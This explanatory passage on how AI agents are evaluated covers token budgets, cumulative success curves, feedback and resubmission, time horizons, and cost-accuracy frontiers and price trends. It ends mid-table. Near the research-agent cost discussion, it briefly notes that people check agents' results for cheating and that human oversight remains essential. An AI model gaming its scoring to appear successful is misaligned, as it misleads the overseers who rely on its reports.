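Comparing averages can also take many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 15.7σ²/δ² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues' typical σ was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference would take 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point difference would take 36. For the invented task, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take 23 runs per agent, which would cost $1,840 at $80 a run.

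## Score as a function of the token budget

More runs make an average more precise, but only for the token budget those runs had. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks with 3 million tokens each might solve 80% with 10 million, and repeating the smaller runs would not show this. Evaluators therefore plot success against tokens. Rerunning a benchmark at every limit would be expensive, so they usually run it with one high limit and use the records to count how many tasks the agent solved within each lower limit, which gives a cumulative success curve.

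### Building the curve

Suppose an agent tries five tasks, with a cap of 10 million tokens on each.

| Task | Tokens used when the agent first solved it |
|---|---|
| A | 0.4 million |
| B | 1.5 million |
| C | 3 million |
| D | 8 million |
| E | not solved by 10 million |

Task C counts as unsolved at every budget below 3 million tokens and as solved at every budget from 3 million upwards. Treating the other tasks in the same way gives a curve that rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 1.5 million, 60% at 3 million and 80% at 8 million. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write the calculation as

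S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1[κᵢ ≤ t],

where N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final score of run i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the run had reached its final score by budget t, and 0 otherwise.

On pass/fail tasks, sᵢ is 1 or 0. On graded tasks, a run adds nothing to the curve until it reaches its best score. A run that scores 0.50 early and 0.52 much later counts as 0 until it reaches 0.52, so at small budgets the curve can lie well below the average best-so-far line.

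For task E, the record shows only that the agent would need more than 10 million tokens, if it could solve the task at all. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Similarly, when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived past the end of the trial.

The score at the cap is therefore a lower bound on the score at larger budgets. With 50 million tokens, this agent would have solved either four or five of the tasks. The cap also lowers the measured average token use. The four solved tasks took 3.2 million tokens on average, but this average leaves out task E, the hardest. Counting task E as 10 million raises the average to 4.6 million, which is still too low.

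A curve that is still rising at the cap suggests that more tokens would bring more successes, but it doesn't show how many. A flat stretch is only weak evidence of a ceiling. If the cap had been 7 million tokens, the invented curve would have been flat from 3 million onwards, even though the agent was about to solve task D.

The left side of the curve comes from cutting long runs short, as do the early points on a progress curve, so it can't show how an agent would have worked if it had known that its budget was small. To measure that, evaluators would have to tell agents the limit and run the tasks again.

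### Seven benchmarks with raised limits

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave agents far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Their main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold. When the working text grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the run could continue.

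Each model worked on each task ten times. In five runs, the agent got the same neutral acknowledgement after every submission. In the other five, it was told whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Agents could submit up to 999 times, but a second language model ended the run if it judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

The researchers added results from two AISI cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered a partly different set of models and always included feedback. In "capture the flag" tasks, the agent must find a hidden string by breaking into a program or system. *The Last Ones* is a single simulated attack on a company network, scored by how many of its 32 steps the agent completes.

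| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Points gained beyond the usual limit | Curves still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software repairs) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some models |
| FrontierMath (12 advanced problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly newer models |
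| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | one or two models |
| HealthBench (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| Capture the flag (71 tasks) | – | 50 million | – | all ten models |
| *The Last Ones* (one attack) | – | 100 million | – | three of five models |

The gains are averages over models and feedback conditions. Where the usual limit is a range, the gains are measured from its upper end. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differ widely between models, and with 12 FrontierMath problems, each problem is worth more than 8 points.

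AISI's July 2026 synthesis of this research reports a much larger effect for software. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The small gains in the table start from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, so most of the improvement came within the range of limits that other evaluators already use, and an evaluator at the low end of that range would have missed much of it. AISI doesn't say whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. Starting from a success rate of 40%, a relative increase would give 50%, while an increase in percentage points would give 65%.

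"Still rising" is also a generous label. McFadyen and colleagues apply it when the last doubling of the budget adds points at a rate of at least 1 per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points for the doubling. Each model made 430 runs on TerminalBench in each feedback condition, so two successes during the last doubling would be enough. A model whose curve is labeled "still rising" may therefore have very little left to gain from a larger budget.

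A curve can flatten for opposite reasons. On *The Last Ones*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested, stopped improving apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

If nothing else changed, a higher token limit could raise each success rate by at most the share of runs that used up their tokens without solving the task. With feedback, that share was only 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 4.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, 5.0% on FrontierMath and 13.2% on TerminalBench. Most of the other failed runs ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, so a new idea, or a scaffold that helped the agent find one, would have helped more than extra tokens.

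### What feedback and resubmission add

An agent that may submit repeatedly and learns whether each answer is correct will get a five-option multiple-choice question right within five submissions, even if it knows nothing about the subject. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Feedback still helped considerably on the remaining questions.

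| Benchmark | Points gained after the first submission, without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Only the differences for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were statistically significant. With feedback, an agent learns that a plausible answer is wrong and that it should keep looking. In the runs that eventually succeeded on these two benchmarks, agents with feedback made slightly more submissions on average, which suggests that some of them would otherwise have stopped at a wrong answer.

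A curve with feedback therefore measures how often an agent can find a correct answer when something reliable checks its work. Programmers often have such a checker because they can run tests, but a patient with a medical question would have no way to tell the agent that its first two answers were wrong.

The curves without feedback also overstate the agent's performance, because a run counts as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Suppose an agent answers 12, then 15, then 12 again, and the correct answer is 15. The run scores 1, although a user who took the last answer would get the wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct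 repair kept it.

On HealthBench, agents gained a lot from resubmitting but almost nothing from tokens beyond the usual limit of 16,000. They made 90% of the resubmission gain within three submissions, so the two results are consistent if those submissions came early in the run. Most of the improvement would then come before 16,000 tokens, and a chart that starts there wouldn't show it.

### Splitting the tokens between several runs

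An evaluator with 10 million tokens can give them all to one run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the score for each option from the same records, by truncating the records of long runs. For the ten-run option, they counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, in effect assuming that someone can pick out the successful run.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
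|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

(For HealthBench, success here means a score above the median of 0.38.)

The first two benchmarks consist of questions that agents answer without tools, so starting over uses few tokens. On the other three, the agent has to explore files or run programs before it can answer. Splitting a small budget across ten runs leaves each with too few tokens to finish that work, so a single long run does better until the total budget is large.

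Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget into several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although 12 problems are too few for small differences to mean much. A benchmark that allows many short runs could therefore show less improvement in the newest models than a benchmark that allows a single long run, even with the same total number of tokens.

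### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the tokens agents used with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks. For each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Even in these runs, tasks that took people longer needed more tokens, so inefficient agents can't fully explain the increase.

The number of tokens a task needs grows roughly as a power of the time it takes a person, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens, though this varies widely from task to task. AISI's rough examples imply a steeper rise, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. Between a minute and an hour, that is roughly a 1,000-fold increase, while an exponent of 1 would give a 60-fold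 increase.

Under either explanation, a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A skilled person would need about 20 hours to complete *The Last Ones*, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen models complete some of the steps, but not the whole attack.

The limit therefore affects a model's time horizon, which depends on the longest tasks the model can solve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual calculation. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. They then fit a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. A common form of the curve is

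P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls. At t = h, the agent has an even chance. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which P(t) is 0.8. If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

AISI calculated the 80% horizon for its cybersecurity tasks at several token limits. The best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly 14 hours at 50 million, about a sevenfold increase for twenty times the tokens.

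If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is

log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65.

Each doubling of the tokens then multiplies the horizon by about 1.6, so doubling the horizon takes nearly three times the tokens. AISI reports that one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range of budgets, a sixfold gain that gives a similar exponent, 0.60.

If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, and the tokens needed grew in proportion to human time (an exponent of 1), the horizon would have become 20 times as long. The smaller gain suggests that agents fail many long tasks for other reasons, such as an early mistake that they never discover. The 2-hour figure may also somewhat understate what agents can achieve with 2.5 million tokens, because AISI calculated success at smaller limits by censoring the runs, without asking agents to plan for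 fewer tokens.

### What the budget does to the trend

Charts of time horizon against release date normally use a logarithmic vertical axis, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. If using 20 times as many tokens made every model's horizon seven times as long, the line would move up without changing slope.

AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, measured at 2.5 million tokens. A sevenfold increase in horizon is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate. Two charts could therefore differ by more than a year on when models reached a given horizon, only because the evaluators had set different token limits.

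The slope changes too, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released in the year before the July 2026 synthesis, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, so horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. This conversion is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

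Part of the difference comes from the token limit. An old model that fails every task longer than 20 minutes rarely needs 50 million tokens, so the smaller limit hardly affects its score. A new model that can do ten-hour tasks needs far more tokens to finish them. As models improve, the same limit therefore understates their ability more.

McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on individual tasks to find the source of the gains. Newer models solved more of the tasks in at least two runs on all six benchmarks, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

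METR's trend is now steeper than AISI's estimate at the small budget. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months.

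These figures come from a different kind of limit than AISI's. METR gives each run a token limit and a time limit, then checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, aiming for a horizon that more tokens wouldn't change much. If the limits still cut off some of the longest runs, the 27-hour figure is too low, and the trend is probably too shallow as well, because the newest models are the ones that have some success on those tasks. The 27 hours isn't comparable to AISI's 14 hours, which is an 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks.

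The human times behind the horizons are uncertain too, but they affect the trend much less than a small token limit does, which changes its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data under different assumptions about how long people take. Counting the people who tried a task and failed made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, and a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

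Equal steps along a straight line on such a chart can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

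Extra tokens also help most where agents can check their own work, as in programming. On HealthBench, where feedback is weak, larger budgets brought almost no benefit. METR's trend covers mainly tasks that agents can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

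### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed token limit keeps a comparison fair. If one model gets 50 million tokens per task and another gets 2.5 million, the difference between their scores partly reflects their unequal budgets. Without any limit, the highest score could go to the developer willing to spend the most.

A modest token limit can also match what people are willing to pay for. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which at a constant rate is about 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million more tokens per run, but doubling from 50 million takes 50 million more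 for the same gain. Someone with thousands of routine tasks might sensibly stop early, so a score at 2 million tokens is more informative to them than one at 50 million.

Large token budgets matter when assessing whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack, because a determined attacker may need only one success and may be able to afford many tokens. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average. Results at small budgets still matter because they show what attackers with few resources could do.

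A fair comparison gives every model the same token limit, but that limit can be high. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range, so that a reader can find the score at 1 million tokens as well as at 50 million. An evaluator who has paid for the long runs can calculate scores at smaller limits from them without paying for more, although the agents might have planned differently under those limits. Models that use the same number of tokens can still differ in cost, because companies charge different prices per token.

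Readers often can't tell whether two published scores come from equal budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their five main benchmarks, including developers' announcements, research papers and leaderboards. Forty-two gave no token limit, and 47 gave no time limit.

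## The dollar axis and the cost-accuracy frontier

Token prices vary widely between models. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared agents, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Evaluators therefore also plot accuracy against dollars, with one dot for each agent.

On such a chart, the cost-accuracy frontier is the set of agents for which no other agent is both cheaper and at least as accurate. You can find it by sorting the agents by cost, keeping the cheapest, and then keeping each one that solves more tasks than every cheaper agent. The table does this for five invented agents.

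| Agent | Cost per task | Tasks solved | On the frontier | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40% | yes | $2.50 |
| C | $2 | 45% | yes | $4.44 |
| B | $3 | 70% | yes | $4.29 |
| D | $4 | 65% | no | $6.15 |
| E | $10 | 80% | yes | $12.50 |

Agent D is excluded because B is cheaper and solves more. Agent C passes this test, but a user with many tasks could do better by sending half of them to A and half to B, which would solve 55% for an average of $2. Some evaluators therefore draw the frontier as straight lines between agents and leave out any agent below the lines, including C.

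The frontier also shows what each extra success costs. Moving 100 tasks from agent B to agent E adds $700 to the bill and solves ten more of them, so each additional success costs $70, compared with E's average of $12.50 per solved task.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each configuration its own dot, because the model, the retry limit and the amount of text the agent may read change both cost and accuracy. Users can then choose a configuration that fits their own limits. Someone who needs at least 60% accuracy and can spend at most $5 per task would choose B.

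### Retries and cost per success

Suppose a reliable checker can tell whether agent A has solved a task, and each try has an independent 40% chance of success. The user runs A again after each failure, up to three tries in all. The chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or 21.6%, so A solves 78.4% of tasks. Every task needs a first try, 60% need a second and 36% need a third, which makes the expected cost

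$1 + $0.60 + $0.36 = $1.96.

Three tries of A are therefore cheaper and more accurate than one try of B, which solves 70% of tasks for $3. Two tries of B would solve 91% for an expected $3.90, but five tries of A would solve 92.2% for an expected $2.31.

A comes out ahead because it has a lower cost per success. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, up to k tries succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and have an expected cost of

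c × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / p.

Dividing the cost by the probability gives c/p, whatever the number of tries. That is $2.50 for A and $4.29 for B.

Without a checker, the user doesn't know when to stop or which answer to keep. Running A three times and picking an answer at random costs $3 and still succeeds only 40% of the time, while B succeeds 70% of the time for the same money.

Retries also help less if A keeps failing on the same tasks. In each row below, A solves 40% of tasks on a single try, so you can't tell the three cases apart from one run of the benchmark.

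| Pattern of A's successes | Solved within three tries | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 40% chance on each try | 78.4% | $1.96 |
| Half the tasks have an 80% chance, the rest have none | 49.6% | $2.12 |
| A always solves the same 40% of tasks | 40% | $2.20 |

In the last two cases A is still cheaper than B but solves fewer tasks, so neither agent is better on both cost and accuracy. To find out which case applies, an evaluator must run A several times on the same tasks.

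The checker must also be one that real users would have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises labelling a result "oracle-assisted" if the agent retries only because the evaluator knows the first answer was wrong, since a user would have to pay to find out that it was wrong.

Checking an agent's output can easily cost more than running the agent. If each check costs v, the cost per success becomes (c + v)/p, and B is cheaper once v exceeds about $1.67, which is the cost of 40 seconds of reading by someone paid $150 an hour.

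### Simple retries against complex agents

In 2024, developers were competing for the top places on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with increasingly elaborate agents. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three of these agents and measured both cost and accuracy. One debugged its own failed programs, one wrote reflections on its mistakes, and the third, LATS, explored several alternative solutions.

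They compared these agents with three simple strategies, each of which used the example tests in the problem description as its checker:

- Retry ran the same model up to five times, until a program passed the tests.
- Warming did the same but increased the randomness of the model's output with each try.
- Escalation started with a small, cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure.

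Averaged over five runs of the benchmark, warming solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45, or 1.6 cents per solved problem. LATS solved 88.0% for $134.50, or 93 cents per solved problem. The other two agents cost over 50% more than warming, and neither they nor LATS were significantly more accurate.

Until then, many researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging for the high scores of complex agents. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the evidence didn't support this, because none of the papers they knew of had compared a new agent with these simple strategies. The same problem arose two years later in comparisons of evolutionary search with plain sampling.

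However, HumanEval suits retries unusually well because its problems are short, models often solve them on a second try, and the example tests provide a free way to check answers. The paper acknowledges that planning and reflection could still help on harder work, such as repairing large programs.

The paper argues more broadly that there is no natural limit to how much can be spent on raising accuracy. It cites AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 tries per problem and to over 30% with a million. An evaluator who ranked agents by accuracy alone would reward that thousandfold increase in tries.

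### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The same Princeton group then built a leaderboard that records the cost of every run. Its first results, published in October 2025, cover 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each on average.

The most expensive model run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On the other eight, a cheaper run did at least as well. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 solved 30% of tasks, while o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 therefore cost about 4.5 times as much per solved task.

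Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks, but an agent can be on the frontier without being strong. Kapoor and colleagues start their frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a user can always choose not to run an agent. The first agent on the line is therefore the one with the lowest cost per success, which can be a very cheap model that fails most tasks.

More reasoning often failed to improve accuracy. The researchers compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties.

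If extra reasoning made no difference, chance alone would produce equal or lower accuracy in at least 18 of the 36 combinations. The result is therefore good evidence that more reasoning didn't reliably help these agents, but it does little to show that it harmed them. The Claude models' higher reasoning setting was also only 4,096 tokens, far below the millions of tokens that raised scores in AISI's tests of newer models.

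On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the gap in cost to the scaffold, but the model changed as well, so the ninefold difference has at least two possible causes. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of this benchmark because they estimated that testing it would cost about $20,000.

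Gaps like this affect the frontier because it can include only combinations that somebody has paid to test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but that only nine of the models appear on every benchmark.

### What a dollar figure includes

A published cost may be much lower than what a user would pay. The average cost of successful runs, for instance, leaves out the money spent on failures. Suppose agent A spends 50 cents when it succeeds and $1.33 when it fails, because it keeps trying. The average run still costs $1 and each success still costs $2.50, but an evaluator who averaged only the successful runs would report 50 cents.

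Cached tokens can change the figure even more. Companies usually charge less for text the model has recently processed, which is most of what an agent reads. ResearchGym's $10 budget paid for roughly 40 million tokens of reading and 0.4 million of writing. At the list prices Kapoor and colleagues give for GPT-5, $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, those tokens would cost $54. The company must have discounted most of the reading heavily, presumably because the text was cached.

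How much cheaper one agent is than another depends on how people use them. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, lets a model read each novel once and then answer all the questions together. Tested this way, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the look-up system then costs less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy.

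Development is a one-off cost, so it matters less the more tasks the agent does. The same paper describes an automated search for cheaper prompts on a question-answering benchmark. The search cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. These savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks, so someone with only 100 questions would have lost money on it.

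Research agents add another expense because they train and test models. Two figures from Anthropic show how much the choice of what to count can matter. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its team of nine research agents had cost about $18,000 over 800 agent-hours, or $22 per agent-hour, including both tokens and model training. In August, Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 per hour, counting only its use of the language model, and compared it with the $150 per hour they paid human researchers.

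The $4 per agent-hour leaves out the training runs, so these figures don't show that research agents became five times cheaper in four months. At about 30 minutes each, the 1,660 methods plotted on the August study's charts would have needed about 830 hours on an H200, a powerful graphics processor. Even if every agent had worked for the full 48 hours, that is a third of a processor-hour per agent-hour. At an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour, training would add at least $1.30 to the $4.

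Renting a processor for each agent the whole time would bring the total to $8, so training alone may not explain the gap between the two figures. The studies also used different models and tasks, and scoring each trained model takes processor time.

The comparison with $150 is only between hourly rates, and an agent may need many more hours than a person. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 at $4 each. A human researcher would earn that in 6.4 hours. An agent's hourly rate also falls if it spends much of the hour waiting for training to finish, since it uses few tokens while waiting.

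Neither figure includes the cost of the people who chose the problem, built the scoring system and checked the results for cheating. Anthropic says this oversight remains essential. An hour of human oversight at $150 costs about as much as 37 agent-hours at $4, so people could easily account for more of the total cost than the agents.

### How price changes move the dots

A company can change an agent's position on the chart by changing its prices. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. The same cut would lower agent B's cost in the invented example from $3 to 60 cents per task. B would then be cheaper and more accurate than A and C, so both would leave the frontier, even though no agent's accuracy had changed.

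The date of the prices therefore belongs on the chart. The first results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard use prices from 24 September 2025. A reader who wants to choose an agent today needs today's prices, and can calculate the new cost if the evaluator also published token counts:

cost = new tokens read × price + cached tokens read × price + tokens written × price,

with a separate price for each kind of token. Kapoor and colleagues recommended publishing these counts in 2024, and built a web page where readers could enter their own prices. A single total isn't enough, because tokens written can cost several times as much as tokens read.

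Plotting accuracy against tokens instead of dollars can also change which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it attempted, but on the token frontier for three, because it used tokens efficiently but each token was expensive. Tokens are an imperfect measure of computation, since a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

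A chart with a dollar axis is more useful to someone buying an agent. A researcher testing whether a new design works better may prefer a measure that doesn't change from year to year or favour companies large enough to offer low prices.

A logarithmic cost axis makes price changes easier to follow. Cheap and expensive models fit on one chart, and an 80% price cut moves a dot the same distance to the left wherever it starts. On a linear axis from $0 to $10, the same cut would move agent E by 80% of the width and agent A by only 8%.

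On a logarithmic cost axis, however, a straight line between two agents overstates the accuracy of a mixture of them. Halfway between A and B, at $1.73, the straight line is at 55% accuracy, but a mixture with that average cost would solve only 51% of tasks. The correct line between A and B is a curve below the straight one.

### The falling price of a given score

New models keep moving the frontier towards lower costs. Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

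On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, scoring 75% cost about $0.30 per question with an OpenAI model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. The cost fell roughly 700-fold, much faster than the average.

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The price also falls faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold per year) than for games and puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

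Other estimates differ considerably. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of about 5- to 10-fold per year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, uses cost-per-task measurements from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds that the cost of a given level of performance fell about 30-fold in a year. If these rates held for two years, the total fall would be about 25- to 100-fold by the first estimate and 900-fold by the second.

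| Source | Fall in price per year | Cost of a $100 task two years later |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | $1 to $4 |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $0.59 |
| CatalystNeuro | 30-fold | $0.11 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scores and dates. The main estimate in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), the full report behind the 13-fold figure, covers the years since 2023, while CatalystNeuro's covers only the latest year. An estimate that concentrates on recently reached scores will also be higher, because the price of reaching a score falls faster early on.

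These figures are prices, which can fall without any saving in computation if a company accepts lower profits or larger losses. They are also based partly on short questions that need no tools and have an answer key. For an agent that works for hours, the user may also pay for failed attempts, checks and human review, and there is no reason to expect a person's time to become 13 times cheaper each year.

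### The rising cost of the hardest tasks

The price of reaching any given score is falling, but evaluators keep moving on to harder tasks that need more tokens. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the second trend might outweigh the first at the limit of what agents can do. If so, time-horizon charts would show what is possible at great expense, like Formula 1 racing, and everyday use would fall further and further behind.

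Ord calculates an "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human working time. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes. If horizons and costs per task both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same.

Ord estimated the models' hourly costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On this chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a diagonal line. For each model, Ord found the diagonal that just touches the model's curve, which gives its lowest hourly cost. Beyond the point where they touch, spending rises proportionally faster than the time horizon.

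| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost near the model's longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

Human software engineers cost about $120 per hour on the same chart. GPT-5's lower figure is for tasks that take about 45 minutes, and its higher figure is for tasks that take two hours. GPT-5's cost per task therefore rises from about $10 to $240, a roughly 25-fold increase for tasks less than three times as long.

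Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. But he didn't plot the costs against release dates. His figures also include an exception, since Grok 4 had the same lowest cost as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 cents per hour.

Much of the pattern also depends on the OpenAI models, whose prices METR only estimated using the costs of the older o1. Ord suspects the estimates should be several times lower. On a similar METR chart that used tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller.

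A larger problem is that METR's cost axis shows a spending limit for each task, and most tasks use less than the limit. Suppose a model needs a $10 limit to reach a two-hour horizon because some of the four-hour tasks it solves cost that much, and solving them raises the fitted horizon. The two-hour tasks might cost only $2 each, or $1 per hour of human work, but Ord's method would divide $10 by two hours and give $5 per hour.

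A model could be affordable for most of its work and expensive only on its longest tasks. Measuring this requires recording the amount spent on each task, including failed ones, because a model that fails half of its runs on two-hour tasks costs twice as much per success as per run.

Even if Ord's figures are right, falling prices would limit the delay before a new ability becomes affordable. At $350 per hour, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as a human engineer. If prices fell 13-fold per year, o3 would match the human price for the same work after about five months. If they fell 5-fold per year, it would take about eight months. The delay would grow only if each new generation of agents started further above the human price than the last.

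## How the choice of baseline and scale changes the curve

The vertical axis of a progress curve needs a zero point and a unit, and the chart-maker chooses both. A common choice is the linear normalised score,

z = (s − b) / (r − b),

where s is the agent's score, b is the baseline and r is the reference. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and an agent that beats the reference scores above 1.

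The invented run from the earlier sections ended at 64. The table shows its best score so far on four linear scales.

| Scale | Hour 1 | Hour 3 | Hour 6 | Hour 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 0, reference 100 (the raw score) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Baseline 50, reference 60 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Baseline 58, reference 60 | −3.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
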